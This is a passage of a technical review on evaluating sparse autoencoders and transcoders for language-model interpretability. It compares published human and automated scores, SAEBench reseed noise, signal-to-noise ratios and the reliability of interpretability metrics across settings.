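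The study paired each Gated latent with a ReLU latent from the same model, layer and site, and the same person rated both. Across the 171 pairs, the Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% interval from 0 to 0.26 and a one-sided p-value of 0.060. The interval for each model separately included zero. The researchers concluded that Gated latents were at least comparable to ReLU latents, but couldn't say whether they were better. Judging by the width of the overall interval, a study would need roughly 390 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.13.

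Three months later, *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced the JumpReLU SAE and compared it with Gated and TopK SAEs, using dictionaries of 131,000 latents trained on Gemma 2 9B. Five raters each judged one latent from each of 81 dictionaries, for a total of 405 ratings, 135 per design. The three designs received similar shares of "yes", "maybe" and "no". But with 135 ratings, the 95% interval around a share of 50% extends about eight percentage points either way, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

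The automated half of *Jumping Ahead* was far larger. Google's Gemini Flash described 1,000 latents from each of 154 SAEs, then predicted their activations token by token, as in simulation. The average correlation was slightly higher for JumpReLU than for Gated SAEs. With about 51,000 latents per design, chance in the selection of latents should have little effect, but two features of the set-up make the gap hard to interpret.

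Gemini Flash made its predictions on the same passages it had used to write the descriptions, although it no longer saw the true activations, so a description that fits only those passages can score well. The averages also pool SAEs with very different L0 values. Interpretability tends to vary with L0, so a design can gain from having sparser SAEs in the pool. The researchers stress that scores varied far more among latents within a design than the averages did across designs, and they describe the three designs as similarly interpretable.

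### Explanations without a language model

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, did find a sizeable difference between two designs, using a quite different method. They were worried about descriptions that are too broad. For example, if a unit responds to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", an explanation that predicts activity on every "stop" gets a high simulation score, because the usual test contains few cases of "stop" in other phrases. Measuring this properly with GPT-4 would have been too expensive.

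The researchers instead used an algorithm called Neuron to Graph (N2G), which writes explanations as short token patterns. It takes a passage that activates the latent and cuts words from the front until it finds the shortest ending that still gives at least half the original activation. It then replaces each remaining token with padding to see whether that token matters, and turns those that don't into wildcards. Because the resulting pattern predicts exactly where the latent should be active, the researchers could measure precision (the share of predicted activations that are real) and recall (the share of real activations that the pattern predicts).

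On GPT-2 small, patterns for TopK latents had more than 1.5 times the recall of patterns for ReLU latents, and more than 0.9 times the precision. The dictionaries had the same number of latents and similar L0 values. The usual way to combine the two measures is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Suppose ReLU patterns have a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 0.30 (invented figures), for an $F_1$ of 0.40. Multiplying the recall by 1.5 and the precision by 0.9 gives a recall of 0.45 and a precision of 0.54, which raises $F_1$ to 0.49. Gao and colleagues report the two ratios, 1.5 and 0.9, without an uncertainty interval.

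Token patterns can describe a latent that is active on a fixed phrase, but not one that is active on a topic. The result therefore shows that TopK latents are easier to predict from nearby tokens, not necessarily that they are more meaningful. Explanations can also score well just because the latents are active very often. In a dictionary of 2,048 latents with 512 active at a time, almost any pattern predicts many of the latents.

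Gao and colleagues tried to keep trivial latents from inflating the score by measuring explanation and reconstruction together. They replaced the real latent activations with those predicted by the explanations, decoded the result, and measured how well GPT-2 still predicted text. A trivial latent then raises the score only by what it contributes to the reconstruction. Larger and sparser dictionaries did best on this test.

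### A larger gap: transcoders

The biggest differences in this literature come from changing what the dictionary is trained to do. A transcoder has the same parts as an SAE, but it takes the input of a component of the language model and learns to predict the component's output. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, applied transcoders to the feedforward layers of four models and added a direct linear path from input to output:

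$$f(x) = W_2\,\text{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_2$$

They call this a skip transcoder. The linear path handles the part of the layer's behaviour that needs no latents, so the latents can specialise in the rest. The researchers compared skip transcoders with SAEs that had the same number of latents and were trained on the output of the same layers. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the descriptions and did the scoring. Each cell gives the SAE's score first and the skip transcoder's second.

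| Language model | Active latents | Detection | Fuzzing | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32 | 0.702 / 0.809 | 0.746 / 0.864 | 0.28 / 0.47 |
| Pythia-160M | 64 | 0.672 / 0.811 | 0.718 / 0.869 | 0.30 / 0.42 |
| Pythia-410M | 32 | 0.727 / 0.838 | 0.784 / 0.895 | 0.35 / 0.51 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32 | 0.717 / 0.794 | 0.772 / 0.857 | 0.34 / 0.44 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 32 | 0.758 / 0.796 | 0.805 / 0.846 | 0.35 / 0.44 |

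The skip transcoder scores higher in all fifteen comparisons. In detection, the gap ranges from 0.038 on Gemma 2 2B to 0.139 on Pythia-160M with 64 active latents. The detection and fuzzing scores are averages over 500 latents, but the simulation scores are averages over only 50, and the paper's table has no confidence intervals. Even so, the detection gaps are unlikely to be due to chance in which latents were sampled. If the scores within a dictionary had a standard deviation of 0.15, the difference between two averages of 500 would have a standard error of about 0.01.

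The three scoring methods in the same table rank skip transcoders and SAEs the same way, but they are less consistent on smaller differences, such as the one between sparsity levels. On Pythia-160M, going from 32 to 64 active latents lowers the SAE's detection and fuzzing scores but slightly raises its simulation score. The opposite happens for the skip transcoder.

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose recommend that researchers who study feedforward layers switch to transcoders. However, their comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the design, because the SAE's latents respond to the layer's output while the transcoder's respond to its input, which may simply be easier to describe. On SAEBench's sparse probing test, the two types did about equally well, with skip transcoders slightly ahead in later layers. Absorption was also similar, though those results were noisy. Skip transcoders were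 better at reconstruction. Substituting one into Gemma 2 2B raised the model's prediction loss by 0.53%, against 1.60% for the SAE, and the skip transcoder also raised loss by less on the other three models.

*Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) builds on this result. It compares skip transcoders whose latents are either on or off with ordinary skip transcoders, using the small model SmolLM2-135M. Unlike most comparisons, it reports fuzzing scores both with all latents weighted equally and with each latent weighted by how often it is active.

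### ScopeSAE and direct ratings

*ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses a rating instead of a prediction test. For each token, it uses gradients to estimate which of nine layers in Llama 3.2 1B matters most for predicting the next token. It then trains one TopK SAE on the activation vectors from the chosen layers, whereas an ordinary SAE reads one fixed layer.

A comparison of ScopeSAE with three other methods used OpenAI's GPT-4o to measure interpretability. GPT-4o receives the passages on which a latent is most active, then writes a one-sentence description and rates the latent from 1 to 5 in the same reply. A 5 means a clear pattern with no exceptions, a 4 means one or two exceptions, and a 1 means no discernible pattern. With 64 active latents, 100 latents from ScopeSAE averaged 4.44. RouteSAE, which also chooses a layer for each token, averaged 4.25. A crosscoder, which reads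 several layers together, averaged 4.16, and a TopK SAE on a single layer averaged 4.15.

Zeng and colleagues give no interval for these averages, but the scale itself sets limits on the error. Ratings are whole numbers from 1 to 5, so an average of 4.44 is possible only with a standard deviation between 0.50 and 1.39. For an average of 4.25 the range is 0.43 to 1.56. With 100 latents from each method, the 95% margin on the difference is

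$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2 + s_2^2}{100}}$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two standard deviations. The margin therefore lies somewhere between 0.13 and 0.41. The lead of 0.19 over RouteSAE could be outside it or well inside, and the same is true of the lead of 0.29 over the TopK SAE. ScopeSAE did come first at every sparsity level tested, from 48 to 72 active latents, and luck is a less plausible explanation for a repeated lead than for a single one. On the other hand, a variant of ScopeSAE with a different rule for choosing layers averaged 4.31, which is nearer to RouteSAE than to the main version.

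The rating also measures something narrower than detection does. GPT-4o judges whether a latent's strongest examples look alike, and nobody then uses its description to predict anything. A latent that is consistent at its strongest and erratic elsewhere can get a 5. So can a latent for a single punctuation mark, since the rubric requires only a clear pattern. In a separate check, people rated 100 latents with the same instructions and agreed exactly with GPT-4o on 91 of them. This is good evidence that GPT-4o applies the rubric as a person would, but it doesn't show much about whether the descriptions hold on other text, because the people followed the same procedure.

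Zeng and colleagues also sample only from latents with activations above 15 and at least four active contexts. In ScopeSAE, 5,319 latents pass this filter, about a third of the dictionary, compared with 2,916 in the TopK SAE. They present the higher count itself as a sign that ScopeSAE finds more interpretable latents. But if the two SAEs' activations differ in scale, a fixed threshold can pass different shares of their latents regardless of how interpretable those latents are.

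Like the Matryoshka SAE, ScopeSAE does worse on ordinary reconstruction, with a normalised error of 0.24 against 0.13 for the TopK SAE. Zeng and colleagues argue that most of what it discards interferes with the model's prediction. When they added back the part of the error orthogonal to the prediction gradient, the model's prediction loss rose by 0.33.

### Which numbers can be compared

| Source | Explainer | Scorer | Scoring method | Latents scored | Reported uncertainty |
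|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues | people | the same people | yes, maybe or no | 342, in matched pairs | 90% interval and p-value |
| *Jumping Ahead*, human study | people | the same people | yes, maybe or no | 405, 5 per SAE | 95% intervals |
| *Jumping Ahead*, automated study | Gemini Flash | Gemini Flash | simulation on passages already seen | 1,000 per SAE | spread across latents, no interval for the averages |
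| Gao and colleagues | N2G algorithm | pattern matching | precision and recall | up to 16 activations per latent to build a pattern, 16 more to test recall | none beside the ratios |
| Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 70B | detection, fuzzing, simulation | 500, or 50 for simulation | none beside the averages |
| Karvonen and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o mini | detection, 14 passages | 1,000 per SAE | none stated |
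| Zeng and colleagues | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, same reply | rating from 1 to 5 | 100 per method, filtered | none for the rating |

In the last column, both human studies, with a few hundred latents each, report intervals, but none of the automated comparisons reports one for its main result. Six papers are too few to show how common each practice is in the field. *ScopeSAE* gives no interval for its main result, although Zeng and colleagues report standard deviations over three training seeds for reconstruction, the number of latents that pass the filter and several other measures. Readers have to judge for themselves whether a gap is large enough to matter, which depends on how much a score changes when someone repeats the evaluation.

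The other columns show why scores from different papers can't be compared. This is obvious for a rating of 4.44 out of 5 and a simulation correlation of 0.44, but easy to miss when the scoring method has the same name. For example, detection was used to score two SAEs on Gemma 2 2B. One with 65,000 latents scored 0.839 in Chanin's runs of SAEBench, and one that Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose trained scored 0.758. That gap doesn't show that the first SAE is better.

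The chance levels are different, however. A scorer that ignores the description can get about 0.714 on SAEBench's mixture of passages, but only 0.5 on an even mixture of 50 activating and 50 non-activating passages. Measured as a fraction of the distance from guessing to a perfect score, the first SAE has 0.44 and the second has

$$\frac{0.758 - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} = 0.52$$

so the order reverses. The rescaled figures aren't a fair comparison either. The two evaluations use different explainers, different text collections and passages of different lengths, and the SAEs read different parts of the model.

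Simulation scores have a similar problem. *Jumping Ahead* scores each explanation on the same passages the explainer used to write it. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose use 50 activating passages per latent and no inactive ones, so their correlations mostly reflect whether the scorer finds the right tokens within a passage. Neither paper's scores show how the other's dictionaries would have done on the same test.

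The same caution applies to SAEBench scores computed with different explainers or settings. To compare a new SAE with an old one, a researcher therefore has to score both with the same explainer, scorer, text and mixture of passages, instead of taking the old SAE's score from the paper that introduced it.

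## Repeated runs on the same dictionary and retrained copies

Two dictionaries can go through the same test and get different scores by chance. The sample of latents and some of the passages are random, and the language model's replies can vary between calls. Training adds more randomness, because a second run of the same design from a different random start produces a different dictionary.

Chanin, a co-author of SAEBench, measured both sources of variation in a May 2026 audit of the benchmark. The audit covers six of the evaluations: automated interpretability, the two kinds of sparse probing, SCR, TPP and RAVEL. Chanin repeated each evaluation on the same SAEs, and also trained new SAEs and scored them at many points during training. The audit also includes tests on synthetic data with known features, but these can't include the interpretability score because the data contain no text to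 describe.

### How large a gap has to be

The main test used a Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 latents, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Chanin ran each evaluation five times with different random seeds and turned off activation caching so that no run reused another's data. The interpretability score averaged 0.839, with a standard deviation (the reseed noise) of 0.004.

Suppose a researcher evaluates SAE A once and SAE B once. If each score has an independent random error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the difference between the scores has variance $\sigma^2 + \sigma^2 = 2\sigma^2$, and so a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{2}$. With $\sigma$ known, two equally good SAEs would differ by more than $1.96\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, or $2.77\,\sigma$, in only 5% of comparisons. But $\sigma$ is not known. There is only an estimate $s$ from five runs, which may be too low. The remedy is to replace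 1.96 with the corresponding value from a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, 2.776:

$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,\,4}\; s\sqrt{2} = 2.776 \times 1.414 \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

With $s = 0.004$, the minimum reliable difference is about 0.016. On SAEBench's test, this difference equals 0.22 errors per 14 passages, or 6% of the gap between the score from guessing and a perfect score.

The threshold is uncertain. With five runs, the 95% interval for $\sigma$ extends from about $0.6s$ to $2.9s$, so the threshold based on the true $\sigma$ could be anywhere from 0.007 to 0.032. Three other SAEs, covered below, had standard deviations of 0.003 or 0.004. If the noise is the same for all four, pooling their 20 runs gives a standard deviation of about 0.0035 and a threshold of 0.011.

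Averaging several runs of each SAE lowers the threshold. For $S$ runs per SAE, Chanin gives the formula

$$|\Delta|_S^* = t_{0.025,\,2S-2}\; s\sqrt{2/S}$$

and says that this comes to roughly $1.6s$ for three runs and $1.0s$ for five. The formula actually gives larger values. The printed ones match what it gives without the factor of $\sqrt{2}$.

| Runs per SAE | Value of t | Multiple of s, from the formula | Multiple of s, as printed | Threshold for s = 0.004 |
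|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.776 | 3.93 | 3.93 | 0.016 |
| 3 | 2.776 | 2.27 | 1.6 | 0.009 |
| 5 | 2.306 | 1.46 | 1.0 | 0.006 |

Someone who used the printed multiples would find a difference between equally good SAEs in about 12% of comparisons with three runs and 14% with five, instead of the intended 5%. (The degrees of freedom in this formula also assume that $s$ comes from the runs under comparison. With $s$ taken from the audit's five runs, the multiple for five runs per SAE would be 1.76.)

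The average scores of the two Gemma Scope SAEs, each taken over five runs, differ by 0.019. This gap is more than three times the threshold for five runs, so reseed noise is unlikely to explain it. With a single run of each SAE, the gap would have been below 0.016 about a quarter of the time.

The threshold is also meant for a single comparison. If seven designs were equally good, about one of their 21 pairs would still exceed it by chance. A researcher who tests many variants and reports the largest gap therefore needs a stricter threshold.

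### The same latents or new ones

Chanin repeated the five runs with the same 1,000 latents each time to separate the variation caused by randomly choosing latents from other sources of variation. The table gives average scores, with standard deviations in brackets.

| SAE | New latents each run | Same latents each run | Minimum reliable difference, new latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, 65,000 latents | 0.839 (0.004) | 0.846 (0.002) | 0.016 |
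| Gemma 2 2B, 16,000 latents | 0.820 (0.003) | 0.829 (0.003) | 0.012 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 32,000 latents | 0.860 (0.004) | 0.858 (0.003) | 0.016 |
| GPT-2 small, 32,000 latents | 0.868 (0.003) | 0.867 (0.002) | 0.012 |

Keeping the latents fixed removes about half the variance, averaged over the four SAEs. This is a rough estimate, since the published standard deviations have one significant figure and each comes from five runs. Chanin attributes the remaining half to the language model that writes and applies the descriptions. Some of it may come from the passages, if the seed also changes which passages the code draws.

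A fixed sample makes the score more repeatable but not necessarily more accurate. On the two Gemma SAEs, the fixed latents scored 0.007 and 0.009 higher than the random ones, and averaging more runs on the same latents would not remove that error. Fixed latents are useful for testing a new prompt or judge on a single dictionary, but they don't help compare two dictionaries, because latents with the same index have no particular relation to each other. The published threshold of 0.016 therefore rightly includes the variation from choosing latents at random. Chanin suggests that future benchmarks replace random sampling with a reproducible selection of latents that carries over between training runs.

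Sampling more latents would also reduce the noise. Four times as many would halve it if the errors are independent across latents. Cost is not much of an obstacle, since OpenAI charged about 30 dollars for the interpretability runs in this part of the audit.

Reseed noise measures repeatability only under identical settings, and a score can move more when the settings change. In the audit, the SAE with 16,000 latents averaged 0.820 in the full evaluation but 0.790 in three runs with samples of 200 latents. The drop is about five standard errors, and a smaller random sample should make the average noisier, not lower, so some other difference in the set-up probably contributed. The published SAEBench result for the same SAE is 0.828, which is 0.008 above Chanin's full-evaluation average. That gap is just below the 0.009 threshold for significance in a t-test comparing one run with an average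 of five.

All of these runs also used the benchmark's prompt and judge, GPT-4o mini. If the judge consistently scores one kind of latent too high, it will do so in every run, and the standard deviation will not show this bias.

### Why a repeatable score can still rank badly

How well an evaluation ranks SAEs depends on how large its reseed noise is compared with the differences between dictionaries. An evaluation that gave every SAE a score of 0.84 would have no reseed noise, but it could not rank them. The audit's main noise table instead reports the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation as a percentage of the average score. This is 0.5% for automated interpretability and 4.4% for SCR with ten latents set to zero, which makes the interpretability score look about nine times as precise.

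Most of that advantage comes from the metrics' different baselines. Guessing scores 0.714, so only 0.125 of the SAE's 0.839 is above the baseline, and the standard deviation of 0.004 is 3.2% of that 0.125. SCR is zero when removing latents brings no improvement, so its 4.4% needs no such correction. Measured from their baselines, the two metrics have fairly similar reseed noise.

For a more direct test, Chanin trained four very different SAEs: a BatchTopK and a Matryoshka SAE with 50 active latents per token, and one of each with 100. All four have 32,768 latents and were trained on layer 12 activations from Gemma 2 2B for 1.5 billion tokens. The audit scores each SAE at 28 points in training. A metric that can't distinguish these SAEs is unlikely to detect the smaller differences that researchers usually want to compare.

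The signal-to-noise ratio compares the spread between SAEs with the wobble within each one:

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\text{standard deviation of the SAEs' average scores}}{\text{standard deviation of a score around its own trend}}$$

The averages exclude the first 100 million tokens. The trend is a smooth curve fitted to each SAE's scores, so steady improvement during training does not count as noise. A ratio of 1 means the SAEs' scores differ from one another by about as much as one SAE's score jumps between checkpoints (saved copies from different points in training).

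One way to make the ratios concrete is to ask how often a single checkpoint of each SAE would put a pair in the right order. If the true scores and the errors both follow normal distributions, that probability is

$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arctan(\text{SNR})}{\pi}$$

The last column applies this formula to the audit's ratios.

| Metric | Signal-to-noise ratio | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
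| Reconstruction error | 14.2 | 98% |
| sae-probes | 5.4 to 6.6 | 94 to 95% |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 4.2 | 93% |
| SCR, 2 to 20 latents | 3.5 to 3.9 | 91 to 92% |
| RAVEL | 2.6 | 88% |
| Automated interpretability | 1.8 | 84% |
| TPP, 5, 10 or 500 latents | 1.1 to 1.6 | 77 to 82% |

Chanin writes that picking a winner from one checkpoint is roughly a coin flip for metrics with ratios of 2 or less, including the interpretability score. The 84% estimate suggests that this is too harsh for an average pair of very different SAEs. It is fair for pairs whose true scores are close, and choosing the best of four SAEs is harder than ordering two. The ratio may also make the metrics look more reliable than they are, because each of the four SAEs was trained only once and any luck in that run counts as a real difference between designs. The test also covers only one language model.

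The audit still lists automated interpretability among the metrics to report by default, along with reconstruction, both kinds of sparse probing and RAVEL's main score. The main text even calls it reliable from a single run for almost any plausible comparison. That claim is based on reseed noise, which shows only whether a second evaluation of the same checkpoint would agree. The coin-flip remark is about whether a difference would persist at the next checkpoint, and a gap of 0.02 can hold up under re-evaluation without persisting.

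The advice to report the score makes sense if the score isn't used to pick the best SAE. The interpretability score rises throughout training on all four SAEs, so it responds to large improvements, and it takes little compute. But rising through training is a weak test of a metric, and Chanin has no evidence from synthetic data on whether the score tracks true quality. A researcher who wants to rank SAEs by it should score several late checkpoints of each SAE and report the spread.

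### Training the same design again

A second set of SAEs is closer to the comparisons that researchers usually make. Chanin trained four variants of one Matryoshka design, again on Gemma 2 2B. At each step, the training loss includes the full dictionary and one, two, three or four nested portions of it, with sizes drawn at random. The variants differ only in the number of these portions. Each variant was trained three times with different seeds, and the audit uses nine checkpoints from each run, which makes 108 scores per metric.

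This design makes it possible to divide the variation in a metric into three parts. The first is the variance between the four variants' averages. The second is the variance between training seeds within a variant, and the third is the variance between checkpoints within a training run. The variant share is the first part divided by the sum:

$$\text{share}_{\text{variant}} = \frac{V_{\text{variant}}}{V_{\text{variant}} + V_{\text{seed}} + V_{\text{checkpoint}}}$$

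Pure noise also produces a positive share. In 5,000 simulations with random numbers in place of scores, the share exceeded 0.10 about 2% of the time and 0.20 less than 0.1% of the time. Chanin therefore treats a share above 0.20 as reliable evidence of a difference between variants, and one between 0.10 and 0.20 as weak evidence.

| Metric | Variant | Training seed | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
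| Reconstruction error | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.61 |
| sae-probes, 1 latent | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| RAVEL | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.72 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.77 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.24 |

Only seven of the 34 metrics exceed 0.20: four basic ones (reconstruction error, explained variance, cosine similarity and the fraction of latents that are alive), sae-probes with one and with five latents, and RAVEL's main score. Automated interpretability is in the weak group, at 0.16.

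The cut-off assumes, too simply, that all noise is independent between checkpoints. If a training seed raises the score at every checkpoint in a run, there are only 12 independent results, not 108. A standard F-test on the 12 runs accounts for this. Its statistic is three times the variant share divided by the seed share, and with four variants and three seeds it must exceed 4.07 to be significant at the 5% level. The published shares give about 10 for sae-probes with one latent, 4.4 for automated interpretability and 2.9 for RAVEL, so the interpretability score is barely significant and RAVEL is not. With 34 metrics tested, a result this close to the threshold is still weak evidence. Three seeds are also the minimum for this kind of analysis.

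One variant has the highest interpretability score for two of the three training seeds, and another has the highest for the third. The average rank correlation between two seeds' rankings of the variants by this score is 0.67, the same as for sae-probes with one or five latents. Reconstruction error ranks the variants in the same order for all three seeds.

So the score may carry some information about these variants, but very little of it comes through in a single measurement. After correcting for the luck that remains in the averages, the shares imply that comparing one checkpoint from one training run of each variant would rank a pair correctly about 62% of the time. This is probably somewhat too low, because part of the checkpoint share is real improvement during training, which would affect both SAEs equally at the same stage. It is still much closer to the 50% expected by chance than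 the 84% for the four very different SAEs is. These variants were trained on only 300 million tokens and may not have converged, so longer training could make the differences between them larger or smaller.

The small seed share, 0.11, is surprising given how much retraining changes a dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. In an SAE with 131,000 latents trained on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents had a counterpart in the other copies. TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than ReLU SAEs did, even at the same sparsity.

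A dictionary's interpretability score is an average over its latents, so it hardly changes if retraining replaces them with others that are about as easy to describe. A latent that somebody has studied may still be gone. A stable score is therefore not evidence that a design finds the same latents each time.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* estimates, for each latent, the probability that a similar one appears in an independently trained SAE. The stable latents, those likely to reappear, carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and for the language model's predictions. Most of the unstable ones respond to rare surface forms, such as particular spellings, and each has little effect on its own. SAEBench's average weights both kinds equally, so having many unstable latents can raise a dictionary's score if their triggers are easy to describe.

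### TPP, SCR and the case for Matryoshka SAEs

The audit's firmest recommendation is to stop using TPP and SCR. Noise alone is a serious problem for TPP at its usual setting of ten latents. The SAE with 65,000 latents scored 0.025 on average with a standard deviation of 0.010, so the minimum reliable difference, 0.039, is larger than the average score.

Scores on both metrics can also get worse as an SAE trains. With 50 or more latents removed, TPP fell during training for all four of the very different SAEs. At its usual setting of ten latents, SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. A researcher who relied on SCR at this setting would conclude that further training was damaging the SAE.

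Part of the trouble comes from the classifiers that the metrics depend on. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024), which introduced both metrics, found that SCR works well only if the deliberately biased classifier learns both profession and gender. With large training batches on Gemma 2 2B, the classifier learned so little about gender that its accuracy on it was below 55%. A high learning rate changed which of the two signals it relied on more. An SAE's SCR score therefore depends partly on how a separate classifier was trained. Karvonen and colleagues also found that SAEs trained on a real language model generally scored better than SAEs trained on one with random weights on every metric except TPP. They cautioned that comparing TPP across models may be misleading, because classifiers on the random model start from much lower accuracy.

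One possible defence of SCR is that the SAEs really did get worse. BatchTopK SAEs are prone to feature absorption, and if absorption grows during training, a concept such as gender becomes harder to remove with ten latents. That would also fit the slight rise in SCR at the same setting for the Matryoshka SAE with 50 active latents. But SCR with 50 or more latents fell for the Matryoshka SAEs too, and in the synthetic tests it ranked an SAE with the true features below several trained ones.

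These failures weaken the published case for Matryoshka SAEs, which relied partly on TPP and SCR. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) reported that the design did significantly better than six others on both metrics, and took this as a sign that its latents keep concepts separate. Karvonen and colleagues ranked Matryoshka SAEs first on five metrics, but without TPP and SCR, only absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing remain.

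The absorption result is the strongest of the three. At an L0 of 40, Bussmann and colleagues measured an absorption rate of 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for BatchTopK. The Matryoshka SAE needed one latent on average to represent a word's first letter, while BatchTopK needed three. Chanin did not audit the absorption metric because it measures one fault rather than general quality, so its reseed noise is unknown, but a tenfold difference would still be clear even with a lot of noise. Bussmann and colleagues describe their latents' interpretability scores as comparable to BatchTopK's and better than those of many other designs.

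Other papers have relied on SCR and TPP. A month before the audit, *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) cited results on both metrics, along with gains in sparse probing, as evidence for a new training objective. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026), a later paper, still uses both.

*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026), which Chanin co-wrote after the audit, introduces a method that finds the active latents by repeated updates instead of a single pass through an encoder. On Gemma 2 2B, the paper uses only sae-probes and RAVEL from SAEBench, leaving out automated interpretability scores. It reports three training seeds for its own method and five for each rival. With 524,000 latents, its method reached an accuracy of 0.789 on single-latent probing, against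 0.774 for a Matryoshka SAE. The standard deviation across seeds was 0.002 for both, so the gap of 0.015 is large compared with the variation between seeds.

In the same experiments, BatchTopK had the best RAVEL score, 0.748, among the ordinary SAEs that Vafaii and colleagues trained at this width, ahead of the Matryoshka SAE. These SAEs are eight times as wide as the largest in SAEBench's own suite and were trained on a tenth as many tokens, so the result does not contradict the earlier Matryoshka lead on RAVEL, but that lead may depend on SAE width and length of training.

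## Changing the explainer, the prompt, the text and the examples

Two groups that score the same SAE rarely use the same settings. They may choose different explainers, word their prompts differently or take passages from different text collections, and reseed noise doesn't include the effects of these choices. Van der Ben and colleagues changed such settings one at a time and concluded that the settings account for more of the variation in interpretability scores than the SAE's design does, so a difference between two papers may come from the evaluation rather than the SAEs. Their evidence is strong for the scores of single latents but much weaker for the averages that researchers use to rank SAEs.

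### Four settings and two SAEs

The main experiments use two BatchTopK SAEs, each with an average of 160 active latents per token. The first comes from SAEBench, has 16,384 latents and was trained on layer 8 of Pythia-160M. The researchers trained the second, which has 65,536 latents, on layer 16 of Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model. In each experiment they sampled latents at random, aiming for about 250 active ones, and scored them by simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity.

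| Setting | Versions | What the researchers did |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 4 | described and scored the same latents on the Pile, C4 (cleaned web text), Wikipedia and GitHub code |
| Draw | 5 | picked ten passages at random from a latent's 100 strongest and got a new description from them |
| Explainer | 2 | gave the same ten passages to Gemini Flash and to GPT-4o mini |
| Paraphrase | 4 | kept the original description and had Gemini Flash reword it three times |

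Gemini Flash was the scorer throughout, so the results don't show the effect of changing the scorer. In a fifth experiment, the researchers kept all the settings fixed and compared BatchTopK, Matryoshka and ReLU autoencoders on each language model.

### Two measures of agreement

The main measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between latents:

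$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between latents and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of one latent's score across conditions. The ICC is 1 if every latent keeps its score when the setting changes, and about 0 if a latent's score in one condition does not help predict its score in another. Van der Ben and colleagues follow the convention that a value below 0.5 is poor, 0.5 to 0.75 is moderate, and anything higher is good.

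This invented dictionary has four latents, scored three times:

| Latent | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| D | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

To estimate the ICC from $m$ runs, let $M_B$ be $m$ times the variance of the latents' averages, and $M_W$ the typical variance of a latent's scores around its own average. Then

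$$\text{ICC} = \frac{M_B - M_W}{M_B + (m-1)M_W}$$

For runs 1 and 3, $M_B$ is 0.0258 and $M_W$ is 0.0181, so the ICC is 0.0077/0.0439, or 0.18. For runs 1 and 2 it is 0.95. The estimate can fall below zero if latents differ from one another even less than chance would lead one to expect. (The researchers use this formula for draws and a closely related one for the other settings.)

The second measure is for people who want to pick out the best latents. It compares the $k$ highest-scoring latents from each of two runs using the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of latents in both lists divided by the number in either. Lists drawn from a small pool overlap more by chance, so the researchers divide by the overlap expected from random lists, $k/(2N-k)$ for $N$ latents, and call the result the lift.

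In the example, the top two latents are A and B in run 1 and B and D in run 3. One latent out of three is in both lists, so the overlap is 1/3. Random lists would also give 2/(8 − 2), or 1/3, so the lift is 1, and run 1 did not help predict the top two in run 3. Yet the dictionary's average was 0.70 in every run, so anyone ranking it against other dictionaries would have seen a stable score.

### What happened to single latents

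Each cell gives the ICC for Pythia-160M first and Apertus-8B second.

| Setting changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

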